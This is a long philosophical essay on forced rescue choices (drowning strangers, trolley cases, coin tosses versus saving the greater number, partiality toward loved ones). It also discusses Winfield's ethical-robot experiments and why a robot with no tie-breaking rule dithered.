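# Two Drowning Strangers and the Trolley Cases: How an Autonomous Agent Should Choose Whom to Rescue

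## The two drowning strangers and the trolley cases

The two drowning strangers is a thought experiment in moral philosophy. Two people are drowning off a pier, one to the left and one to the right. A rescuer who has never met either of them has one lifebuoy and time for only one throw. Philosophers use this case and a family of cases about runaway trolleys to work out what people owe to strangers when they cannot help everyone. All of these are forced choices, meaning that every available option leaves someone unsaved or harmed. Designers of driverless cars also face forced choices, because they must set a rule in advance for software that may have to pick between two collisions.

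The basic version strips out whatever might make the choice easier. The rescuer cannot swim, and nobody else is near. A throw costs the rescuer nothing and is certain to save the person it reaches. The strangers are alike in every way that could matter, and the rescuer did nothing to put them in the water. That leaves three options:

- Throw the lifebuoy left. The left swimmer lives and the right swimmer drowns.
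- Throw it right. The right swimmer lives and the left swimmer drowns.
- Throw it to nobody. Both drown.

Nearly everyone condemns only one choice, which is to save neither swimmer. The philosopher Theron Pummer, in *Saving the Many or the Few*, describes a similar case with three swimmers on one side and one on the other, and assumes that doing nothing is wrong before asking whom to save. Elizabeth Anscombe (1967), in *Who Is Wronged?*, had already given a reason, using the example of a doctor with a scarce drug. If the doctor gives the drug to nobody, all the patients can complain, since it was there to meet a need and met none. If the doctor gives it to a patient who needs it, the others cannot say that the doctor owed it to them, because each could make that claim with equal right and the doctor could not have satisfied them all. By the same reasoning, a rescuer wrongs both swimmers by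 leaving the lifebuoy on the pier, but wrongs neither by throwing it to one of them.

Saving neither is also worse for the left swimmer than a throw to the left, and no better for the right one, so the left swimmer dies for nothing. *The moral mathematics of letting people die* (Oxford University Press, 2019) has a version with two life preservers, in which a rescuer who could easily throw both throws only one and lets somebody die pointlessly. Someone who denied any duty to rescue could still defend saving neither, but would then have to defend walking past a single drowning child.

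Each swimmer has a claim on the rescuer, meaning a moral entitlement to have their need count in the decision. An act is required if not doing it would be wrong, and permissible if doing it would not be wrong. So the rescuer is required to throw the lifebuoy to one of the swimmers, and throwing it either left or right is permissible. Philosophers disagree about how the rescuer should choose between them. John Taurek would toss a coin, though on Doggett's reading in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, he probably doesn't think the toss is required. Others think it is fine to throw to whoever is closer.

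### A tie or a dilemma

In everyday speech, any agonising choice is a dilemma, but philosophers usually mean something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out the conditions: morality requires the agent to do each of two things, the agent can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. A person in that position does wrong whatever they do.

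Not knowing what to do is a different problem. A rescuer who cannot tell which swimmer is weaker may worry about choosing wrongly, but as *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) points out, this uncertainty does not mean that every option is actually wrong.

Whether the two swimmers present a dilemma in the strict sense depends on what morality requires of the rescuer. The philosopher Ruth Marcus gave the example of a doctor with two patients equally in need. Greenspan (1983) reports the view that the doctor ought to save each of them, even though saving both is impossible. If that is right, the rescuer on the pier fails one swimmer by throwing the lifebuoy to the other.

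Marcus's view has a drawback that is easier to see in notation. L stands for saving the left swimmer, R for saving the right one, and O for "the rescuer ought to".

1. On Marcus's view, O(L) and O(R) are both true.
2. By a principle called agglomeration, anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. That gives O(L and R).
3. By the principle that "ought" implies "can", it follows that the rescuer can save both.
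4. With one lifebuoy, the rescuer cannot.

A defender of the dilemma therefore has to give up either agglomeration or the link between "ought" and "can", and some philosophers have done so. Marcus's own defence was that a set of rules is consistent as long as people could obey them all in some possible world, such as one where the pier has two lifebuoys. On that definition the rules don't contradict each other, but this does little to help a rescuer who has only one lifebuoy.

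The alternative is that only O(L or R) is true, meaning the rescuer ought to save one or the other. Neither O(L) nor O(R) follows from that, so the rescuer can comply and no contradiction arises. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* presents this as the general result when moral reasons on two sides are equally strong, as they are here. It also fits what people think about the case, since few would tell a rescuer who had just pulled one stranger out of the sea that he had done wrong and would also have done wrong by saving the other.

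Defenders of dilemmas also argue from how the rescuer feels afterwards. A rescuer who saved the left swimmer and watched the other one drown would feel terrible, and most of us would think less of a rescuer who did not. If that feeling is guilt, and guilt is fitting only after wrongdoing, then the rescuer did wrong. Calling the feeling guilt is the weak step, because regret can be just as intense without any belief that one did wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg with too little anaesthetic will regret the pain and still be right to operate. Insisting that the rescuer's feeling must be guilt assumes the wrongdoing that the argument is meant to prove.

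The tie reading is harder to accept in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children will live and which will die, and that both will die if she refuses. The three possible outcomes are the same as those on the pier, and philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist again answer that she ought to save one or the other. But some philosophers find this answer less convincing when each option is forbidden than when each is something the agent ought to do, and Sophie, unlike the rescuer on the pier, has to hand over a child to be killed.

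### The trolley cases

The best-known forced choices differ from the pier on this last point, because in them the agent may kill someone.

Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, introduced the *driver* case. A runaway tram is heading for five men working on the track. The driver cannot stop it but can steer it onto another track, where one man is working, and the tram will kill whoever is on the track it enters. Foot thought it was clear that the driver should steer towards the one man. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, put the case to many people, and all of them thought the driver may turn. Some thought the driver must turn, while others denied this and felt some discomfort at the idea of turning at all.

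Thomson then changed the agent from the driver to a passer-by. In the *bystander at the switch*, the driver has fainted, and the passer-by sees that throwing a switch would send the trolley away from the five and onto the one. In 1985 Thomson judged that the bystander may throw it. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 68% of professional philosophers said they would switch and 8% said they would not, while the rest held another view or could not answer. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, reports that by 2008 Thomson had come to think it wrong for a mere bystander to turn the trolley, and argues for something closer to the original verdict.

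The *footbridge* case is also in Thomson's 1985 paper. The trolley is again heading for five people. The agent is standing on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man, and can stop the trolley only by shoving him into its path. His body would stop it, and he would die. Everyone Thomson asked said this would be wrong.

| Case | Numbers | Who is already in danger | Does the agent harm anyone? |
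|---|---|---|---|
| Two swimmers | One or one | Both | No, whichever way the lifebuoy goes |
| Driver | Five or one | The five | Yes, on either track |
| Bystander | Five or one | The five | Only by throwing the switch |
| Footbridge | Five or one | The five | Only by pushing |

The last column depends on the distinction between doing harm, which is bringing it about, and allowing harm, which is not preventing a harm that comes from elsewhere. A person can do something without moving. Foot's example is an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up, and Thomson's driver can run down five people by just sitting there. Kamm raises a doubt about the driver's row, since one could describe the driver as merely letting an out-of-control machine run on. Thomson answers with the case of a motorist whose brakes have failed, with five people in the road ahead. If he takes his hands off the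 wheel and hits them, he cannot plausibly claim that he only let them die.

The footbridge case is also a standard reason for believing in constraints, which are moral bars on harming someone even when the harm would prevent greater harm to others. Kamm stresses that a constraint takes priority over the good that pushing would do, rather than merely being weighed against it. But a constraint strong enough to forbid the push seems as though it should also forbid using the switch, and this difficulty gave the trolley problem its name.

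No constraint of this kind rules out either throw from the pier. Foot called such choices "aid against aid" and distinguished them from choices between giving aid and doing injury. She held that someone who can rescue either five people or one from a tyrant's torturers must obviously rescue the five. It does not follow that anyone may torture one person to stop the tyrant from torturing five. So a verdict about the switch or the footbridge does not apply to the pier without further argument, and someone can consistently count lives when throwing a lifebuoy but refuse to count them on the footbridge.

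### What such cases test

Kamm defends the artificiality of trolley cases by saying that philosophers build them like scientific experiments, so that rival theories give opposite answers. Pushing the heavy man off the footbridge is right if it is always right to do whatever makes more people survive, but wrong if there is a constraint on harming. Someone who finds the push clearly wrong therefore has evidence against the theory that counts only survivors. Roger Scruton complained in *On Human Nature* (2017) that dilemmas of this sort remove almost every morally relevant relationship and leave only arithmetic. They do remove a great deal, but in the footbridge case most people do the arithmetic and then reject the answer, which is hard to square with his complaint.

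The same method works on a decision rule, whether a person or a program follows it. We change one fact, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the choice changes. Suppose a rule picks the swimmer on the left, and we then swap the two swimmers' places. If the rule still picks left, the choice depended on position, but if it now picks right, the choice depended on something about the person.

A choice that stays the same when a feature changes is harder to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses a pair of cases from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Smith seems no worse than Jones, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Scott Hill objects that the cases do not match, because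 Jones could have killed the boy or let him die, while Smith could not have merely let him die. Shelly Kagan objects to the inference from one pair to all pairs. It assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the moral total wherever it appears, but features might combine in some other way. Kamm also holds that a feature can behave differently in different settings. On these views, if two verdicts differ, the feature matters in that setting, but if they are the same, it may still matter in others.

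We can vary the pier case by changing who the people are. Pummer finds it hard to deny that a rescuer may favour a friend over strangers. Anscombe allowed rescuers a great deal of freedom, but still thought that a man acts badly if he rescues the rich ahead of the poor because he thinks little of the poor. How the people came to be in danger can matter too. Thomson imagines that the five on the track are gangsters dressed as workmen, who tied the one man to the other track hoping that somebody would turn the trolley onto him.

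Another factor is how many people are on each side. If there is a second swimmer on the right, *The moral mathematics of letting people die* gives an argument for going right, in which the left swimmer's claim balances one of the claims on the right and leaves the other unbalanced. Anscombe saw nothing wrong with going left.

Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill (2024) observe that the classic cases assume perfect information, so if the trolley turns, one person will certainly die. Foot noted that real life is different, since the man on the side track might find a foothold in the tunnel wall and cling on as the tram went by. When a rescuer must choose between two people, a difference in their chances of dying can break the tie. Suppose an oncoming train threatens two strangers, and a rescuer can reach only one. One stranger has a one-in-two chance of dying if hit, and the other has a one-in-a-hundred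 chance. The Oxford University Press essay holds that the rescuer must, other things being equal, help the person in greater danger.

The remaining feature is the default, meaning what will happen if the agent does nothing. Kamm isolates it with a trolley case in which five people are on each track. An agent who cared only about numbers would be indifferent, yet it seems clear that the bystander must not turn the trolley, because doing so would kill five people to save five others. On the pier the numbers are also equal, but both swimmers will drown if the rescuer does nothing, so the default gives the rescuer no reason to prefer either one.

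## Equal claims, coin tosses and unequal numbers

The rescuer on the pier must save one of the two swimmers but has no reason to prefer either. Some philosophers think the rescuer may simply pick one, while others think fairness requires a lottery, such as a coin toss. Either way, one person lives and one dies. The choice of method matters more when there are five people on one side, because a coin toss then saves fewer lives on average than rescuing the five.

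### Picking or a lottery

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave an example in favour of lotteries. A society can give some benefit to A for certain, or it can toss a coin between A and B. The outcome is equally good whichever of them gets the benefit, so anyone who judges only by outcomes will be indifferent between the two policies. Diamond preferred the toss, because it gives B a chance.

The philosopher John Broome argues that fairness requires equal claims to be satisfied equally. If two swimmers have equal claims and there is only one lifebuoy, the only way to do this is to let both drown, which would be perfectly fair but terrible. An equal chance of rescue matters because it is the nearest substitute, and Broome calls it a "surrogate satisfaction" of each claim.

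Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, argues that a chance of rescue is no substitute for a rescue. Suppose the rescuer will either toss a fair coin or save the swimmer whose name she wrote down earlier, and the swimmer on the right has no idea whose name it is. His prospects look the same to him either way, so he has no reason to give anything up for the coin toss. Now suppose he has grounds for thinking the name is slightly more likely to be his. If he cares only about surviving, he should hope she goes by the name. But if a fair chance were good in itself, in addition to the survival it might lead to, he should hope for the coin toss whenever the name gives him only a small enough advantage. Henning finds this absurd, and it is hard not to agree, because a chance of rescue is worth having for the rescue it might lead to.

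A defender of lotteries can instead argue that a coin keeps bad reasons out of the decision. A rescuer who tosses one cannot favour the swimmer who looks more like her, for example. Henning replies that many methods with unequal chances do this just as well. One, adapted from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, is to choose a day of the year at random and save whoever has the next birthday after it. If the left swimmer's birthday falls a week before the right swimmer's, the left swimmer wins on about 358 days out of 365. The chances are very unequal, but a rescuer who does not know the birthdays cannot use this method to favour either swimmer.

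Simply picking can be innocent too. Henning imagines a rescuer who, as psychologists later discover, picks the person in the brightest shirt 99 times out of 100. The shirt triggers the choice, but the rescuer does not treat it as a reason, just as someone who asks a stranger for the time does not think that stranger deserves the question more than others in the street. Habitually picking people of one race would be different, and Henning agrees that rescuers should keep such biases out. But he doubts that this supports a general duty to toss a coin, because a racist rescuer would probably go wrong earlier, by failing to see that the swimmers had equal claims. This reply is less convincing than the others, since a coin toss would still keep prejudice out of the final choice, even if prejudice can also affect the decision to toss.

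A lottery is therefore a sensible precaution for rescuers who have grounds to distrust themselves. Henning concedes that it also lets the rescuer tell the loser's family that both swimmers had the same chance, which is more consoling than hearing that the choice was arbitrary. Neither point makes it wrong for an unprejudiced person on a pier who has to act to pick a swimmer arbitrarily.

Public bodies may face stricter rules, because they owe the public some proof that they are impartial. Henning thinks that even they should not toss a fresh coin for every case. Suppose that a rescue service repeatedly has to choose between a man and a woman. Separate tosses could, by chance, favour men over a long run. The service could instead write out an alternating sequence (woman, man, woman, man) and its reverse, and toss a coin once at the start to choose between them. Everyone who later needs rescue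 will have had an equal chance, and the totals for men and women will come out even.

Another objection to requiring a toss is that it takes time. If a delay of a few seconds cuts the throw's chance of success from 100% to 90%, the toss gives each swimmer a 45% chance of living. Without the toss, swimmers who had no idea whom the rescuer would pick would each put their chance at 50%, so both would prefer an immediate throw. This shows only that a duty to toss is overridden when the delay endangers the swimmers, which Broome can accept because he already weighs fairness against the good of saving people. The objection also has little force against a computer, which can generate a random number in far less time than it takes to move an arm.

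Walden (2014), in *The Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, argues that a rescuer who always throws to the left is already holding a lottery, an objection to coin tossing that would apply even if a toss took no time or effort. Nobody decided which swimmer would fall in on which side, so chance has already distributed them, in what Walden calls God's Lottery (without meaning that anyone runs it). A coin toss and a fall from a pier are both ordinary physical events. If the world is deterministic, neither could have gone any other way, and if it is not, there is no obvious reason to think the coin more random than the fall. The rescuer's ignorance does not favor the coin either, because a rescuer who has heard only that there is one person on each side knows no more about who is on the left than about how a coin will land.

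Lang and Lawlor, in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, reply that a rescuer tosses a coin to show equal concern for the people in danger, and nature cannot show concern for anyone. In an example from Henning, a racist ship's captain leaves someone to die because of the colour of their skin. A few days earlier, a colleague had tossed a coin to decide whether to join the captain's shift, and if the colleague had been there, the captain would have hidden his racism and chosen differently. The victim's fate therefore depended on a coin, but nobody would say that the captain had held a fair lottery. Henning suspects that a chance event counts as a lottery only if someone uses it in order to make the decision depend on it. A rescuer meets that condition by settling on the left before looking at the water, but not by looking first, recognising a face on the left and then saying that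 the left swimmer has won nature's lottery.

### A robot with no way to break a tie

Both sides of this argument agree that the rescuer must not stand by while both swimmers drown. Most people could easily pick one, but a machine will do so only if its program includes a way to settle ties. An experiment by the roboticist Alan Winfield shows what can happen when it doesn't.

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) modelled their work on the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. They gave a small wheeled robot, named A after Asimov, a program called a consequence engine. The program simulates each move open to the robot, predicts the outcome for the robot and anyone nearby, and scores the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). Their example is a person walking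 towards a hole in the ground with the robot close by.

| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human, who does not fall |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

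Under this rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot makes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it makes the move that is least dangerous for the human, which in this example means going right and causing a collision. The rule only loosely matches Asimov's law, which forbids injuring anyone, because it allows injury when the alternative is worse. It therefore contains no constraint on harming, but the experiment did not show this because the robot bumps the same person it saves.

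In the laboratory, a second robot, H, stood in for the human, and the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. H could not detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it steered away from obstacles, so A could save it by getting in its way. Every half second, A's program simulated about 30 possible moves up to ten seconds ahead. A intercepted H in every run.

The team then added another stand-in, H2, and started both robots at the same distance from the hole, facing it. Winfield reports in *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) that in 33 runs, A saved one of the two robots 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. A clearly had time to save one. The videos showed it setting off towards one robot, turning almost immediately towards the other and reaching neither, which Winfield calls dithering.

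He explained the cause to the engineering magazine Create Digital. Every half second, the program worked out the consequences of every move from scratch, with no record of its last choice, so its choice could flip each time. In one run that Winfield and colleagues show in snapshots, A had detected danger to both robots by 5.7 seconds after the start and had missed its chance to save either by 10.5 seconds, an interval long enough for nine or ten calculations. Starting from scratch had helped when there was only one H, because it corrected errors in the simulation as A got closer, but with two it made A keep abandoning rescues it had begun.

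In the 19 runs in which A saved somebody, it did so by luck. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, and sometimes the program registered the danger to one slightly before the danger to the other. A then had a head start, and three times it finished the first rescue early enough to carry out a second.

The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between H and H2, partly because Winfield wanted to see what a balanced dilemma would do to the robot, and partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should settle such a rule. That second reason is a good one for not letting an engineer decide whether a child comes before an adult, but a weaker one for leaving out every tie-breaking rule. An instruction to finish the rescue already under way, unless something changes, would probably have prevented most of the dithering without ranking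 anybody. Supporters of picking and supporters of lotteries would both have preferred that to the 14 runs in which the robot saved no one.

Programmers can also introduce a tie-breaking rule unintentionally. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, simulated the experiment on a five-by-five grid, in which each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The ethical part of the program removed the more dangerous moves, and a separate part then chose whichever remaining move took the robot closest to its goal. Human 1 never fell into the hole but human 2 sometimes did, although nobody had decided that human 1 mattered more. The robot always moved first to the same corner, because that was the nearest safe square to the goal, and the hole lay between the robot and human 2 whenever both humans were in danger at once. Dennis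 and colleagues note that the results would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares.

### Buridan's ass

In an old philosophical joke named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, an ass stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose one over the other. The usual answer is that the ass has an excellent reason to eat one of them and can pick either one. The same answer applies to the rescuer on the pier, but the computer scientist Leslie Lamport found a version of the problem that picking does not fully solve.

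In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) places two bales of hay at positions 0 and 1, and an ass starts at a point x between them. A(x) is the ass's position after a fixed time, say a week.

1. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1.
2. A very small change in where the ass starts makes only a small change in where it is a week later. In mathematical terms, A is continuous.
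3. A continuous function cannot jump from 0 to 1 without passing through the values in between.
4. So there are starting points from which the ass is still between the bales after a week, and they form a range, not just a single point.

The same reasoning applies to any length of time, including one long enough for the ass to starve. Lamport concludes more generally that no physical device can be guaranteed to make an either/or decision by a deadline if the decision depends on something that varies continuously, such as distance. This applies to both the rescuer's arm and a robot's motor.

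People tend to suggest giving Buridan's ass a rule for when it cannot decide, such as "if in doubt, go left". Lamport answers that the ass must then decide whether it is in doubt, which raises the same problem again. Random jitter does not help either, because it can push one ass off the point of perfect balance but can just as easily push another onto it. Going left every time would work, since it removes the decision. A rescuer could do the same if every case were a perfect tie, but real cases are often only close to a tie, and someone still has to judge whether a given case is close enough to treat as one.

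In practice the danger is tiny if the device has a little time. Computer engineers ran into the problem in circuits that must decide whether a signal arrived before or after a given moment. In a well-designed circuit, the probability of still being undecided falls exponentially with time. If it halved every microsecond, for example, it would be below one in a quadrillion after 50 microseconds. Lamport worries more about drivers at railway crossings, who have only a few seconds and may switch back and forth between the brake and the accelerator while the train approaches.

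Winfield's robot behaved much like that driver, but for a different reason. Its program produced a definite answer every half second and then replaced it, rather than getting stuck between two answers. The robot failed in 42% of runs, a rate far too high for Lamport's principle to explain. Designers cannot fully escape the limit Lamport proved, but they can make its effect negligible. They can prevent most dithering by having the machine stick to its choice.

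### Five on one side

When a move endangered several humans, Dennis and colleagues' program added up their danger scores, so that the robot would harm as few people as possible. If five swimmers on the right can all hold on to the same lifebuoy, and one swimmer is alone on the left, a robot with this program would save the five. Whether the numbers should decide such cases is a famous argument in moral philosophy. Most people would say the robot was right to save the five, but John Taurek denied in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that anyone has a duty to save the larger group.

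In Taurek's main example, a man called David will die unless he gets the whole supply of a drug, while each of five other people needs only a fifth of it. Taurek first supposes that the owner of the drug knows and likes David. Most people would allow the owner to give it to him. But liking someone is a poor excuse for breaking a real duty. If the owner had already sold the drug to the five, he could hardly withhold it because he was fond of David. Taurek concludes that the owner had no duty to save the five. He adds that if David owned the drug, he could take all of it without wronging anyone, and that a stranger may do for David what David may do for himself.

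Both steps are doubtful. A real duty can give way to friendship, just as duties to rescue strangers often give way when the rescuer would have to sacrifice a great deal. And a person may sometimes do for himself what a stranger may not do for him. For example, a man may refuse to give up his arm to save somebody's life, but a bystander who could save either one man's arm or another man's life ought to save the life. So even if David may save himself and his friends may save him, a rescuer with no connection to any of the six could still have a duty to save the five.

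Taurek's other argument does apply to such a rescuer. He responds to the common claim that five deaths are worse than one by asking for whom they are worse. David's death is worse for David, and the deaths of the five are worse for each of the five. Nobody suffers all five losses, so saving David would not be five times as bad for anyone. Taurek thinks adding up deaths makes sense only if we value people as we value paintings in a burning house, where we want to save as many as we can because each is worth something. He cares about a person's death because of what that person loses, and none of the five loses more because four others die too.

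Taurek therefore finds no reason to favour the five as a group, and he would toss a coin to show equal concern for all six people. He says he would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty. John Sanders points out that the same reasoning would apply to a choice between one person and ten billion.

Lang and Lawlor think the question "better for whom?" has an easy answer: saving the five is better for the five. No single being has to gain five lives for this to be true, just as no single being has to receive the fairness of a coin toss. Fairness is a comparison between people, and nobody can see that a 50% chance is fair by looking at one person's prospects alone. Jules, one of two people on a rock in their version of the case, would much prefer the 100% chance he would have if the rescuer went straight for the larger group. If Taurek can look beyond each person's point of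 view to compare their chances, he can also compare how many of them live.

They add an example in which somebody has made equally important promises to six people and can keep either five of them or only the sixth. It would be odd to say that the promiser has no more reason to keep five promises than one just because no single person received all five. This is a persuasive answer to Taurek's puzzlement about what could make five deaths worse. But it does not by itself establish a duty to save the five, because Taurek could admit that more people benefit and still deny that this outweighs fairness to David. Barnett (2021), in *Save the Five*, tries to answer Taurek on his own terms by looking at each person's prospects before anyone knows who is in which group.

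The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argue from the idea that everyone should count. They start with a tie between one person on the left and one on the right. Then a second person appears on the right. If the rescuer still tosses a coin, he is acting just as he would have without her. She can complain that her life made no difference to his decision, although the life of the person on the left made a difference by creating the tie. They conclude that the rescuer can give her life the same importance only by letting it break the tie. The same reasoning applies to a third, fourth and fifth person on the right.

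Michael Otsuka (2000) objected that this argument covertly adds up people's claims. Scanlon's theory lets people object to a rule only on their own behalf, not as a group. The second person on the right has no complaint when we compare her only with the person on the left, because their claims are equal. She breaks the tie only if we combine her claim with that of the person beside her, which Scanlon's theory was meant to rule out. The objection is serious for Scanlon, but it doesn't show that combining claims is wrong, so a rescuer who was never committed to considering people one at a time can ignore it.

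Otsuka later argued that people who refuse to combine claims contradict themselves. Cohen describes the case in *Don't Count on Taurek*. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. One pill would restore the use of both arms to A, B or C, and more pills would not help them further. Susan would regain the use of one arm with one pill, both arms with two, and both arms and a leg with three.

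- Giving one pill each to Ann, Bob and Carl is better than taking Carl's pill and giving it to Susan, because Carl would lose two arms and Susan would gain only one.
- Taking Bob's pill for Susan as well makes things worse again, for the same reason.
- Taking Ann's pill too, so that Susan has all three, is worse still, since Ann would lose two arms and Susan would gain only a leg.
- But someone who compares people only one at a time must also prefer giving Susan all three pills to the plan we started with, because three limbs for Susan matter more than two for Ann, or for Bob, or for Carl.

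The doctor's comparisons form a cycle in which each plan is worse than some other. If the doctor may count people, the last comparison no longer holds, because three people with two arms each outweigh one person with three limbs.

Kirsten Meyer replied that when people start out equally badly off and could all gain something serious, none has a stronger claim, even if one would gain somewhat more. The doctor could then hold a lottery. Cohen thinks this cannot be right when the difference is large. Suppose two people who were equally well off fall into volcanoes, and one would suffer far more than the other. Both harms are serious, but a rescuer who can reach only one person should surely save the one who would suffer more. Taurek's followers can still avoid the circle by rejecting the comparisons in the first three steps, but those comparisons are much easier to believe than the claim that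 numbers never count.

### What each procedure costs

The rescuer can meet the requirement that each extra person make a difference without always saving the larger group, because extra people could make a difference to the odds. Jens Timmermann (2004) proposed a lottery in which each person gets a number, and the rescuer draws one and goes to save its holder. If the holder is one of the five, the rescuer must also save the other four, who can use the same lifebuoy. This is a weighted lottery, meaning that it gives the groups unequal chances. The five are saved if any of their numbers is drawn, so their chance is five in six.

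We can compare the procedures by their expected number saved, the average number of survivors. If p is the probability that the rescuer saves the five, this number is 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p.

| Procedure | Chance for each of the five | Chance for the one | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Timmermann's lottery | 5/6 | 1/6 | About 4.33 |

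Compared with saving the five outright, the coin loses two more lives on average, and Timmermann's lottery loses two-thirds of a life more. The coin gives the person on the left a one-in-two chance of rescue, and the lottery gives them one in six. The lottery also answers the complaint that Kamm and Scanlon describe, since every extra person on the right gets a number and improves the odds for that side. Kamm and Scanlon's argument therefore rules out Taurek's coin, if it succeeds, but leaves open whether to save the five outright.

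Walden objects that a rescuer could just as well draw the number of somebody to abandon. Five times out of six, the number would belong to one of the five, and the rescuer would have to leave all five to drown. The person on the left would therefore have a five in six chance of rescue, and the expected number saved would drop to about 1.67. Both draws give each person one number, and Walden sees no way to choose between them except by how many people each would save. Timmermann could answer that people in danger have a claim to rescue but nobody has a claim to abandonment, so it makes sense to draw a winner rather than a loser. But this does not explain why the five should accept a one in six risk that all of them will die.

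An onlooker also can't easily tell from a single rescue which procedure the rescuer used. Bradley, in *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, points out that saving the greater number is a rule about what to do, while tossing a coin is at least partly a rule about how to decide. If the rescuer saves the swimmer on the left, he has broken the rule of saving the greater number, but an onlooker who saw only the throw could not say whether he had tossed a coin, drawn a number or simply picked.

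### Weighing numbers against chances

Lang and Lawlor are pluralists. They think it is valuable both to save more people and to give each person a chance, and that either value can outweigh the other depending on the case.

In one thought experiment, meteorites are heading for two islands, Alpha and Beta, which have about a hundred million people each, and a third country can destroy only one of the meteorites. Its president is about to toss a coin when a researcher reports that Alpha has 100,000,002 people and Beta has 100,000,001. It seems absurd that one extra person should settle the matter, so a rule of always saving the greater number gives the wrong answer here. In another version, the second meteorite is heading for Tom, who is alone in the Pacific, instead of Beta. Tossing a coin now seems absurd, so a rule of always equalising chances also gives the wrong answer in some cases.

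Someone who favours equal chances could make an exception for catastrophes. Lang and Lawlor reply that this already admits that numbers can outweigh equal chances. The exception is also hard to word. If it applies only when one of the two outcomes would be a catastrophe, it doesn't cover a choice between saving a hundred thousand people and saving a hundred billion, where both outcomes are catastrophes but the numbers still matter.

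The arithmetic helps to explain why the cases feel so different. Compared with saving the larger group, tossing a fair coin reduces the expected number of lives saved by half the difference between the groups. With five people against one, the toss loses two expected lives and gives a 50% chance to one person who would otherwise have had none. Between Alpha and Beta, it loses only half an expected life and gives a 50% chance to more than a hundred million people. But it also takes a 50% chance away from everyone on Alpha, and they lose slightly more in total than the people on Beta gain, so counting chances cannot by itself favour the toss. Lang and Lawlor have to say that the equality of the chances is worth something, and worth more when it affects more people.

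They also appeal to *United States v. Holmes* (1842). After a shipwreck, crewmen threw men out of an overloaded lifeboat, sparing the crew, the women and the children. The court convicted Holmes and held that the crew should have drawn lots. Drawing lots could have saved the same number of people, so if only numbers mattered, the crew's way of choosing would not have been wrong. This supports the view that something besides numbers counts, at least when there are several ways to save the same number. The case is weaker evidence about the pier, because the crewmen killed the people they threw overboard.

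Pluralism does not specify how much a fair chance is worth, so it often gives no definite answer. Lang and Lawlor accept this, and think it is better to be unsure about hard cases than to have a simple rule that gets some of them wrong. They are fairly confident that the rescuer should save five people over one. With two against one, tossing a coin saves only half a life fewer on average than saving the two. That is the same loss as between Alpha and Beta, but the toss gives a chance to just one person who would otherwise have none. Many people would save the two without tossing, and Lang and Lawlor leave it to others to work out exactly when a toss stops being worth the expected loss of life.

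## Which facts about the people may count

Until now the rescuer has known nothing that sets one swimmer apart from the other. Suppose she learns something. The left swimmer is her brother, or is nineteen, or capsized the boat, or is a heart surgeon. Facts like these fall into four kinds:

- a tie to the rescuer, such as kinship, friendship or a promise
- what the person stands to lose, which depends mostly on age and the years of life left
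- responsibility, either for this accident or for past wrongs
- usefulness to other people, such as patients or children

### A wife and a stranger

The philosopher Charles Fried imagined a man who can save only one of two drowning people, his wife or a stranger, who are at equal risk. Hardly anyone thinks he should toss a coin, but Fried wanted to show that saving the wife is also fair to the stranger. As Callcut explains in *Tough Love* (2005), Fried's idea was that when impartial reasons favour neither person, the man may act on his own attachment. Only chance put him on deck and his wife in the water. The stranger's spouse could just as easily have been on deck, so the stranger has lost something like a lottery.

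This makes the marriage a tie-breaker, which is probably too weak. If numbers count, a tie-breaker can't justify saving a spouse instead of two strangers. Yet Tenenbaum (2023), in *Can't Kant Count?*, reports that most philosophers would let a rescuer save a beloved daughter or spouse instead of two strangers.

Bernard Williams objected to the search for a justification. He hoped that the man's motive, fully spelled out, would be that the person drowning was his wife. A man who adds that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife has, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". Williams's concern was that a husband who consults morality before he jumps in seems colder than a loving husband should be, not that he loses time.

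Defenders of impartial morality can reply that a principle may justify what the man does even if he never thinks of it. He only has to be the sort of person who would not have saved his wife if saving her had been wrong. Callcut tests this reply by making the man the captain of the ship, who can save either his wife or a large group of other passengers. Saving her now looks wrong, because a captain has a duty to treat all his passengers fairly. Callcut doubts that a man who deeply loved his wife could or should abandon her, because a love that always stayed within the limits of morality would be neither realistic nor attractive. That is a good reason to forgive a captain who saves his wife, but a weaker reason to think he acted rightly, since the passengers boarded a ship whose captain had taken on a duty to them.

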